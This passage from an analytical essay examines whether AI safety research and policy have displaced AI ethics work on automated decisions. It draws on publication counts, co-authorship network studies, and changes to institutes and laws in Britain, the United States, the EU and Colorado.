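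Research on present systems also doesn't necessarily address delegated decisions. Better handling of mislabelled data might make a hospital's risk score more accurate, but it won't help a patient appeal a decision based on it. The review also left out papers specific to a single application, so it may have excluded some of the work on benefits or bail that is most relevant to this question.

### How Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers

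Silva and Oduro (2026) report a count that runs to 2025 in *Whose Safety?*, where they ask whether AI safety leaves out racism against Black people. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he were humanity in general. They suspected that AI safety researchers do something similar when they decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They derived three predictions and stated beforehand which results would contradict them.

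They collected the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover ethics. They then had language models do the sorting:

1. One model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, the reliability and explanation of ordinary models, or general machine learning. In doubtful cases it chose ethics or safety, so as to lose few relevant papers. This left 8,374.
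2. A second model, with longer instructions, judged whether the ethical or safety concern was the paper's main goal, one of its goals or a side note. Dropping the side notes left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.
3. For each remaining paper, the second model also recorded the main topic, the kinds of evidence, any mention of harm to people and any treatment of race.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running a model from a different developer on samples of the papers. They report both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. If the models agree on a share *a* of papers, and would agree on a share *e* by chance, then

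κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first step, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. These last two figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 72 per cent of papers by chance, because most papers pass this test.

One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements between the models and agreed with the study's own label in 96. At the first step, however, she agreed with the other model in 18 of 30 cases, each time because the study had kept a paper it should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed. The labels are reliable enough to show a large trend, but a difference of a few per cent between two totals could easily come from labelling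 errors.

### Number and share

The trend is certainly large. Safety went from 34 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers at the ten conferences | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| AI ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| AI safety as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| AI ethics as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |
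| AI ethics as a share of the two fields together | 90% | 49% |

Paper counts show no sign that AI safety research has displaced AI ethics. The number of AI ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total number of conference papers nearly tripled, so the field's share of all papers rose slightly. But its share of ethics and safety papers combined fell from nine in ten to about half.

Because the conferences grew so much, a safety paper did not have to take a place from an ethics paper. The two fields' combined share grew as papers on other subjects fell from about 95 per cent of the total to 88. But a politician's adviser with time to read only ten papers on the dangers of AI would now read less about ethics. If she had picked them at random from these conferences, about nine would have been on ethics in 2020 and five in 2025.

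Silva and Oduro also say that the share of AI ethics papers at the machine-learning and language conferences, leaving out the three ethics ones, "fell to 4.2%" in 2025. That share is slightly above the average for the previous five years, roughly 4.1 per cent, although a fall sounds like the displacement that critics expected. They show the earlier values only in a graph, but the average can be estimated from their other figures. The seven conferences published 65.8 per cent of the 4,226 ethics papers, or about 2,780. Subtracting the 836 from 2025 leaves about 1,945 for the previous five years, out of 47,881 papers.

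The share of AI ethics at the other seven conferences did fall in 2025, but from a recent peak. Silva and Oduro say that the ethics conferences published 40 per cent of all ethics papers in 2020 to 2022 and 32 per cent in 2023 to 2025. These percentages put the share at the other seven at roughly 3 per cent in 2020 to 2022, 5 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and 4.2 per cent in 2025. Because the published percentages are rounded, each of the first two estimates could be off by about 0.7 of a percentage point, though the order would stay the same.

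If AI ethics had kept its 5 per cent share, those seven conferences would have had about 1,000 ethics papers in 2025 instead of 836. The shortfall is around 160 papers, or between 30 and 290 allowing for rounding. This is probably the best available estimate of a loss in published work, but it assumes that the share would have stayed at 5 per cent, which may have been a temporary high after ChatGPT. The figures also don't link the drop in share to safety. The American grant cancellations probably explain little of it, since researchers must have written many of the 2025 papers before April of that year. The 2025 total is still higher than the yearly average for 2023 and 2024.

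### What counts as safety

Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from AI companies' risk frameworks and the field's research agendas. This definition is close to the narrow one that critics attack. They chose it because the companies' frameworks determine when a company has to act, and they admit that others define the field more broadly.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also count work on robustness and explainability as safety research, so a paper on how to stop blurry photographs from fooling an image classifier can qualify. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety with papers in their own collection. Silva and Oduro had classed only 27 per cent of these as safety, 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics.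 The two teams agreed much more often about ethics papers, in 81 per cent of cases.

The choice changes the relative size of the fields completely.

| Count | Source of the papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro, narrow definition | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Roytburg and Miller, broad definition | Twelve conferences, 2020 to 2025, without two of the largest for 2025 | 2,874 | 2,959, plus 609 that mix the two |

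Safety, broadly defined, was already a substantial field before the extinction warnings of 2023, because researchers had been working on robust classifiers for years. The series in which safety's share rose thirteenfold covers only narrow AI safety. It is therefore the right series for testing the distraction argument, but a poor measure of how much work people do to make AI safe in general.

Even the narrow definition of safety is generous about interpretability, which Silva and Oduro include whenever it yields general insight into how a model works, even if the work is on toy models. Interpretability and monitoring together made up 32.5 per cent of the safety papers in 2025. Many of the people who do this research are curious about neural networks and don't think of themselves as part of a movement to prevent extinction. Without the interpretability and monitoring papers, safety would have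 had about 865 papers in 2025, well behind the 1,213 on ethics, and the two fields would have been almost exactly level at the machine-learning and language conferences. Whether safety overtook ethics in 2025 therefore depends on how one classifies interpretability, but safety grew much faster either way.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the word "safety" has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, including some that concern mental wellbeing. They argue that this expansion has both benefits and drawbacks, but decline to say whether it is progress. One drawback for anyone counting papers is that a field can appear to grow because researchers have started to use its name.

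### Very few papers on extinction

Silva and Oduro assign each safety paper one main topic. Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398) together account for 72 per cent of the total. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

Very few safety papers at the ten conferences cover the topics closest to the extinction warnings. There are 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on controlling a model that might resist its operators, and 1 on biological risk. Together, these 28 papers make up 1.3 per cent of the conferences' safety research.

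This complicates the usual version of the distraction argument, because a researcher who gave up studying biased hiring software to work on safety most likely went on to study how people trick chatbots into misbehaving, which is also a present problem. It is also slightly awkward for the safety field, which seeks funding on the grounds of catastrophic risk.

The 1.3 per cent may understate how much research is motivated by catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro left out company reports, preprints and workshops, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. An abstract also may not reveal a researcher's motive. Someone may study the inside of a small neural network because she fears that a later one will deceive its makers. Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that researchers prefer to explain such work through smaller problems.

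### Which questions ethics papers ask

Displacement would matter most if researchers stopped asking some of the ethical questions that delegated decisions raise. The topics that Silva and Oduro assigned to ethics papers give some idea of whether this has happened, although they didn't design the list for that purpose.

| Question about a delegated decision | Nearest topics in the list | Papers |
|---|---|---|
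| Should a machine decide at all? | None. Some papers may be under public-sector AI or under normative and philosophical foundations | 25 and 313 |
| Who answers for it? | Regulation and standards; audits of particular systems | 140 and 67 |
| Can the people affected contest it? | Contestability and recourse; explanations for affected people | 70 and 31 |
| Does it decide as intended, and fairly? | Allocative fairness | 883 |

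Allocative fairness, meaning fairness in handing out things like loans, jobs and university places, is the largest topic in AI ethics apart from privacy, with 21 per cent of all ethics papers. Contestability, explanations for affected people and public-sector AI together have 126 papers, or 3 per cent. Papers about whether automated decisions treat groups equally outnumber papers about how someone might challenge such a decision by more than 12 to 1.

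The 3 per cent figure understates how much of AI ethics is about delegated decisions, because most of the 883 fairness papers presumably concern such decisions. Each paper is also assigned only one main topic, even if it addresses several questions. *Against Predictive Optimization*, for example, criticises the accuracy and fairness of risk scores and the lack of appeals, and asks whether anyone should use the scores. A model limited to one topic would probably classify it under fairness.

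Still, the imbalance fits the technical turn that followed the COMPAS dispute. If the growth of AI safety had caused the imbalance, it should have worsened as safety research grew, but Silva and Oduro found that the make-up of ethics research hardly changed. Fairness stayed near 40 per cent of ethics papers and privacy near 22 per cent. They don't publish yearly figures for the small topics, so contestability could have shrunk without affecting these shares, but it was already too small to have shrunk much.

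What counts as ethics differs a lot between conferences. At two of the biggest machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy. At the three main ethics conferences, researchers spread their work across governance, participation and accountability as well. These three conferences, where questions about appeals and responsibility are most welcome, grew from 138 papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025, faster than the others.

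The older work on delegation did not appear at these conferences. Citron published *Technological Due Process* in a law review, and Matthias published *The Responsibility Gap* in a journal on ethics and technology. A count of law, philosophy and public-administration journals might show far more papers that ask whether an agency should automate a decision. It might also show that these papers have become rarer. Silva and Oduro's data can't test either possibility, because they cover the part of AI ethics closest to computer science, where researchers would be most tempted by safety grants and a paper about administrative law would fit least.

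### Harm to people, and how researchers study it

*Whose Safety?* reports that only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Much of this difference follows from the instructions given to the model. Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts would be expected to mention it. They also told the model not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract warning that AI might kill everyone would be recorded as mentioning no such harm.

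The figures on evidence don't have this problem.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers mostly run tests on models. These tests can show what a model can be tricked into saying, but they would have caught hardly any of the failures in Robodebt, because the averaging worked as specified. To find that kind of harm, someone has to study a system in use and talk to the people it affects. About 17 safety papers in six years drew on a system in use.

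About 200 ethics papers did so, which is better but still fewer than one in 20. More than two-thirds of ethics papers also rely on automated metrics. These figures offer little support for the idea that AI ethics researchers would be studying places like welfare offices if it weren't for AI safety.

Research on race shows how dividing work between safety and ethics can leave a gap. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Several of the ethics papers found that software for removing toxic language, a typical safety measure, works badly for people who speak African American English. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their sorting rules send most work on social bias to ethics, so they rely instead on the wording of the abstracts, which does not depend on those rules.

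The critics' complaint is fair, because if a safety measure silences some users more than others, safety researchers ought to be the first to report it. But this is a gap in AI safety research, which is different from AI safety displacing other people's work. Ethics papers focused on race grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of ethics research every year.

### Who writes with whom

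If the two fields compete for people, it matters whether they draw on the same ones. Roytburg and Miller built a network from their set of 6,442 papers, linking researchers who had written a paper together. They excluded anyone with only one paper, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. They report that 83.1 per cent of links stay within one field and that a handful of people keep the two fields connected, but their tables support a more modest conclusion.

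They labelled papers with a list of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. If a paper matches *s* safety keywords and *t* ethics keywords, its score is

*s* / (*s* + *t*),

which is 1 for a pure safety paper, 0 for a pure ethics paper and something in between for a mixed one. They scored each author in the same way from all of that author's papers. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 27 per cent came out as pure safety, 22 per cent as pure ethics and 51 per cent as mixed. In other words, half of the people who publish repeatedly on these subjects use the vocabulary of both.

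Roytburg and Miller can't be right to describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Coauthors both get their paper's keywords, so an author with only safety papers can't have written with an author who has only ethics papers. If the network contained only these two kinds of author, the figure would be 100 per cent by definition. The links between the fields must involve authors whose work covers both, whom Roytburg and Miller have apparently assigned to one side or the other.

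Their other figures fit this reading. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. Out of every 100 links, that works out at 47 within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between them. The links within the two fields therefore make up exactly 83 per cent of the total, without assuming any third group.

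The same keywords also push the figure up. If a student and her supervisor have written two papers together and nothing else, they will have the same score whatever the papers were about, and so will always count as a link within one field. If researchers in two groups of this size paired off at random, about 51 per cent of links would stay within a group. The observed figure is much higher, and some of the difference is surely due to researchers preferring their own field. To find out how much, one would have to shuffle the papers' labels and then score the authors again. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the authors' labels instead, which breaks the built-in connection between co-authors and makes the result look more striking than it is.

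Their claim that the connection between the fields depends on a few people is even weaker. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many chains included the best-connected authors.

| Share of chains between the fields that pass through | Actual network | Same network with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
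| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

So the chains would be nearly as concentrated if the labels meant nothing. Like most co-author networks, this one depends on a few professors with dozens of collaborators. Roytburg and Miller also report that when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains passing through the top 1 per cent fell to zero, as it did in the shuffled network.

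An appendix to the preprint gives evidence that the two fields are not closed to each other. Within five steps, 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers can reach each other, compared with 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each field and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. A typical ethics researcher is therefore slightly easier to reach from AI safety than from elsewhere in AI ethics. Within three steps, though, ethics pairs are more often connected than mixed pairs (2.3 per cent against 1.8 per cent), so people do work more closely with others in their own field. AI ethics looks like many small, separate groups, some of them near AI safety.

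Part of the mixing comes from the broad keywords. The safety list includes explainability, robustness, and ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", which can easily turn up in a paper about fairness. Under Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, fewer people would count as mixed and the fields might look further apart.

### Shared problems and changes of topic

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for problems that AI ethics and AI safety have in common. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of which they collected from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. The totals are nearly equal because of how they collected the papers, so they can't be used to compare the sizes of the fields. They found that ethics researchers concentrate on injustice and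 harm that has already happened, while safety researchers concentrate on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Both groups worry about transparency, whether published results can be reproduced, and weak governance.

They recommend working together on these shared problems and warn against what they call compartmentalized coexistence, in which one side works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and nobody examines how the two interact. Both sides can then neglect important subjects, plausibly including whether to delegate a decision at all. A safety researcher may regard that question as a matter for ethics, while many ethics researchers work on making the decision fairer. Transparency, the most promising of the shared problems, helps here only up to a point. Robodebt's formula was simple enough to print in the letter, and publishing it would have helped people contest their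 debts, but someone would still have had to consider their objections.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, like Silva and Oduro, compare papers, which can't show whether any researchers moved from one field to the other. The publication records of the 2,328 mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network could show this. Some have probably always worked on both subjects. Others may have moved from fairness to red-teaming when the money and the students did, as the distraction argument predicts, and some may have gone the other way. Roytburg and Miller group all of an author's papers together, regardless of date. But they have published their data, and the papers have dates, so someone could put each author's work in order and count how many moved in each direction after 2022.

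## Laws, public institutes and company policies, 2023 to 2026

Machine-learning conferences could publish more papers on AI safety without rejecting papers on AI ethics, but a parliament has limited time. If worry about future AI reduces work on present harm, the effect should be easiest to find in government. Several governments have weakened or postponed work on discrimination and automated decisions since 2023. In the United States, however, the officials who cut work on fairness also cut work on safety.

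### What governments agreed at Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The signatories noted that people were already using AI in housing, employment, education and justice. They listed fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy among the issues governments needed to address and called all of them "critically important", but left them largely to existing international bodies. Their own agenda covered "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, and what those models might do if attackers used them or if no one could control them.

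This division of labour does no harm if somebody else does the other half. The declaration does not cover how a person might appeal against an automated decision, or whether to automate the decision at all. Kamala Harris objected to the emphasis at the time. Victor Zhenyi Wang quotes her asking whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs.

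The new British AI Safety Institute had a wider brief than the summit's agenda suggests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out plans to evaluate models in four areas, one of which is effects on society, including biased outputs, loss of privacy and systemic discrimination. It also suggests that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data and help the public report harm from systems in use. In 2024 the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its research on societal impacts.

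The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also took an interest in bias. The institute's agreement with outside researchers encouraged them to look for discrimination in what models produce, according to Smith (2025) in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*.

In 2023, worry about advanced AI seems to have created some new public work on bias, contrary to the distraction argument. But this work was limited, because the British institute was to study only the most advanced AI and had no power to regulate. It would therefore never have examined a program like the one behind Robodebt.

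Wang says the term "AI safety" could cover so much because it is a "boundary object", an idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on exactly what it means. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which dealt with civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons together. In September 2024 he warned that national security concerns could come to dominate the idea, since officials competing with China could present controls on computer chips as safety measures.

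### From safety to security in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech".

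Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper or with Summerfield's appointment. The institute's work did change unless it had been doing very little about bias, in which case it lost very little.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, thought the change might leave a range of harms unaddressed. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) replied in effect that it did. He said his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which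 supports ways of reducing discrimination. He gave no figures for money or staff, so the letter doesn't show whether the work moved or shrank.

Kyle wanted the institute to study the most serious risks, and bias ranks below biological weapons in seriousness. Richards and colleagues had predicted this kind of loss when they objected to ranking problems by urgency. The British change is therefore probably the best evidence for the policy version of the distraction argument.

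But the new priorities were mostly weapons and crime, and the reasons Kyle gave were national security and economic growth. He announced the new name together with an agreement to explore how Anthropic's AI could improve public services. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on responsible AI at a summit in Paris (Fortune, 2025). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* also describes the change as a turn towards defence. Crawford, who co-founded AI Now, was among the first to call worry about superintelligence a distraction, so her former colleagues had good reason to blame that worry if they thought it was responsible.

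Kyle did keep one concern specific to AI safety. His letter mentions that danger might come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them.

### The American institute loses both words

President Trump's administration was less supportive of AI safety. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) identifies innovation, national security and competition as the forces behind the administration's policy. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The American institute's staff had not been invited. A week later they learned that the administration's mass dismissals of recently hired officials would include their institute.

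NIST then reportedly revised its agreement with the institute's outside researchers. Smith, citing *Wired*, writes that the agency removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". An Associated Press story in the New York Sun, *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*, describes the same deletions. The reported removal of safety and fairness together suggests that safety had not been pushing fairness out of American policy.

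The Associated Press reported in *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (The Star, 2025) that "woke AI" has replaced discrimination as the problem that the White House and Republicans in Congress want to solve. A House committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies about their past efforts to "advance equity". In July 2025 Trump banned federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, which his order defined to include diversity and inclusion. According to Michigan Public (2025), the order called such ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI". Trump used the language of existential risk, but he was not worried about machines escaping control. The same hostility to diversity work was behind the cancellation of the research grants that spring.

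In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that regulators had used national security as a pretext for censorship. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the centre's tasks, which readers can compare with the original British plan.

| Area in the British plan of 2023 | British institute after February 2025 | American centre after June 2025 |
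|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Kept, with a new team for crime | Kept |
| Effects on society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Bias dropped | Not listed |
| Weaknesses in models and their safeguards | Tests of models from any source | Kept, with special attention to foreign models |
| Loss of control | Kept, according to Kyle's letter | Not listed |

The American centre's tasks omit both discrimination, the main concern of AI ethics, and loss of control, the most distinctive concern of AI safety. They include representing the country against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. But MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the change more reassuringly, as the same core mission under a new name. That description is fair for tests of cyberattacks and weapons.

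The word "bias" later returned with a different meaning. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of a consortium of more than 280 organisations and gave it six task groups. One of them, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with the research agency of the American intelligence services on misinformation, leaks and faulty reasoning, so that analysts can rely on language models. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

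The consortium may not have done much before this. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to identify any work on discrimination that the consortium gave up.

### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains some of the most extensive rules on automated decisions. It bans a few uses of AI, which rules out delegation in those cases. For "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide about jobs, credit and public benefits, it imposes duties such as managing risks and allowing for human oversight.

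Most of those duties were due to start in August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

In 2024, European legislators scheduled the rules for makers of the largest models to take effect before the rules that protect people such as rejected loan applicants. The first set now applies, while the second has been postponed by 16 months, and a critic could object to that gap. The European Commission defended the delay on the grounds that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed lighter burdens. Both reasons concern the cost of compliance and do not depend on a belief in superintelligence.

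The high-risk duties probably wouldn't have applied to Robodebt anyway. The Act covers AI systems, and a program that only carries out rules written by people generally doesn't count as one.

### Colorado rewrites its law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to adopt a comprehensive AI law. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, education and health care. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects every year. The legislature delayed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect.

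Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* describes the pressure on the state. Businesses complained that the law was unworkable. In December 2025 Trump issued an order that singled out the law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop enforcement, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first such move against a state AI law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement.

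Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, so the lawsuit shows that someone can warn about extinction and also fight rules on present harm. It doesn't prove that people who give such warnings generally do so, because a company has an obvious reason to oppose a costly law whatever its owner believes about extinction, and the administration that took xAI's side was opposing state regulation of AI in general.

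Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the state has dropped the duty of care, the risk programme and the annual assessments. From 1 January 2027, a company that uses software to materially influence an important decision must tell people so. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's role in it. On request, the company must also tell that person how to correct inaccurate data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who can overrule the software and does not simply defer to it.

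The law firm Jones Walker called an earlier draft of Colorado's law the clearest case anywhere of cutting back AI regulation. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues instead that the state has moved its attention from the technology to its results. Each is right about part of the law, because legislators removed the duty to prevent discrimination but kept much of what helps people contest decisions. Research has nearly the reverse emphasis, with far more papers on fairness than on appeals.

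If a law like this had covered the Australian department that sent Dana her false debt, its simple averaging software could have counted, because the definition doesn't mention AI. The department's lawyers could have argued that the software was only a calculator, which the law excludes. If that argument had failed, Dana would have received a plain explanation and could have asked for a person to review her case. Her right to correct data might not have helped, because her employer's annual figure was accurate and the error lay in averaging it. The outcome would have depended on the reviewer. If the department had refused a proper review, she could not have sued it under this law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, as National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains.

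For now, he can't do so either, because a federal court has barred him from starting enforcement for a period that both sides agreed on. Companies must still comply from January. He scheduled a 26 October 2026 hearing on the detailed rules, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

The old law's annual assessments could have made officials consider the harm before they sent any letters. But they mainly covered discrimination, and Robodebt went wrong for people with irregular earnings, whatever their race or sex. Neither law would have required anyone to justify automating the decision.

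### Frontier laws in the same states

While Colorado was narrowing its law, other states were adopting laws on frontier models, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to AI Law Tracker, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. Silva and Oduro cite announcements by the governors of California and New York in 2025 as signs that politicians have shifted their focus from harm to the public towards catastrophic risk.

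Frontier AI laws do little for anyone in Dana's position. They mainly address what a powerful model might do, and do not limit which decisions a bank or welfare agency can automate. It would be a real loss if they replaced rules on automated decisions.

So far, however, some of the same states have adopted both. An Illinois law on AI in employment, which amends the state's Human Rights Act, has been in force since January 2026. In September 2026, California, which had adopted a frontier law in 2025, banned employers from letting AI alone decide a dismissal. The ban comes close to the rule Weizenbaum wanted, since it reserves a decision for people even if a machine could make it well. Its value depends on how much a manager must do before a dismissal counts as her own decision. Connecticut took a smaller step. Mills reports that since 1 October employers there have had to disclose in official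 layoff notices whether AI was involved.

A proper test would compare states that took up frontier bills with similar states that didn't. Let *F* be the average change in the number of rules on automated decisions in the first group, and *O* the change in the second. The effect of the frontier bills is then

*F* − *O*,

and the distraction argument predicts a negative number. Suppose the first group adopted three new rules each on average and the second group two. The difference would be +1, but it might only mean that some legislatures like regulating technology. A researcher would also need to read the rules, because Colorado would count as having a law in both 2024 and 2026 although it gave up half of the protection. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

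Lobbying may also explain any difference between the two kinds of law. A frontier law places most of its costs on a handful of developers, while a law on automated decisions places them on thousands of employers, lenders, insurers and landlords across every legislator's district. The second kind would probably meet wider opposition even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction. Incidents with AI agents in 2026 have also given legislators a more immediate reason to regulate frontier models.

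### What triggers action inside companies

Concern about catastrophe has influenced companies' own rules much more clearly. Many developers of advanced models publish a frontier safety framework that describes dangerous abilities. They test each new model for these abilities and commit to stronger safeguards if it crosses a threshold.

Silva and Oduro, drawing on an international report on AI safety, find that these frameworks concentrate on cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so they would not require a company to act if its model worked much worse for Black people applying for housing or jobs.

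They identify two exceptions. The chip maker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, covers harm from ordinary use without malicious intent, including discriminatory outcomes.

The omission may be partly because a discrimination threshold is hard to define. Suppose a company had to act whenever its system treated two groups differently by more than 10 percentage points. By ProPublica's measure of false alarms, COMPAS had a gap of about 21 points between Black and white defendants, so Northpointe would have had to act. By Northpointe's own measure, the gap was about 4 points, so it would not have had to act. A developer of general-purpose models also may not know which landlords or employers use its model to choose people.

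This is a weak excuse, because companies also have to make debatable choices when they decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. NVIDIA avoids picking a single number by sending the case to a committee.

Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks influence which tests people build, and that those tests influence which research gets funded. This is plausible, but their own count of papers shows that ethics research grew while companies were adopting the frameworks. The frameworks also don't exempt a company from discrimination law, and there is little sign that they replaced earlier triggers for discrimination. They do show what companies first chose to promise.

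Commercial interest could explain that choice just as well as sincere worry about catastrophe could, since a threshold for loss of control may not affect sales for years.

### AlgorithmWatch's argument

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make the same point about money in their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, arguing that longtermist ethics suits companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their current business. In their view, companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits won't matter if it destroys humanity.

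Their deeper objection is to calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs any present injustice. They accept that work on present and future harm could in theory be complementary, but they think such calculations make cooperation impossible. In their view, no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh dignity and autonomy.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple chains of causes. In a longer chain, human rights violations might weaken democracy, weaker democracies might fail to cooperate, and people might then be unable to deal with a catastrophe. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that establishing how common this bias is would require empirical research.

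Those who argue that safety research has displaced the ethics of delegation cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy as evidence of political influence. The fellowship placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that Open Philanthropy had access to an important office. It doesn't show displacement, because they don't name anything the senators would otherwise have done about hiring or benefits software.

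Defenders of AI safety can answer that governments have mostly not reasoned as AlgorithmWatch describes. Britain had reason to test whether models help people make biological weapons without counting future generations, because an attack would kill people alive now. Governments can also prepare for a catastrophe without putting a price on rights. A legislature can guarantee an appeal against every automated benefit decision, whatever it costs, and then decide how much of the remaining budget to spend on preventing disasters.

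The American record also raises doubts about an argument from AlgorithmWatch. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote in September 2025 that longtermism and effective altruism fit well with political activity by the Trump administration. By then the administration had targeted the safety institute for dismissals, dropped "safety" from the institute's name and left loss of control out of its published tasks. The administration's enthusiasm for powerful AI may suit people who expect superintelligence to be wonderful, but the administration had done little for people who fear it.

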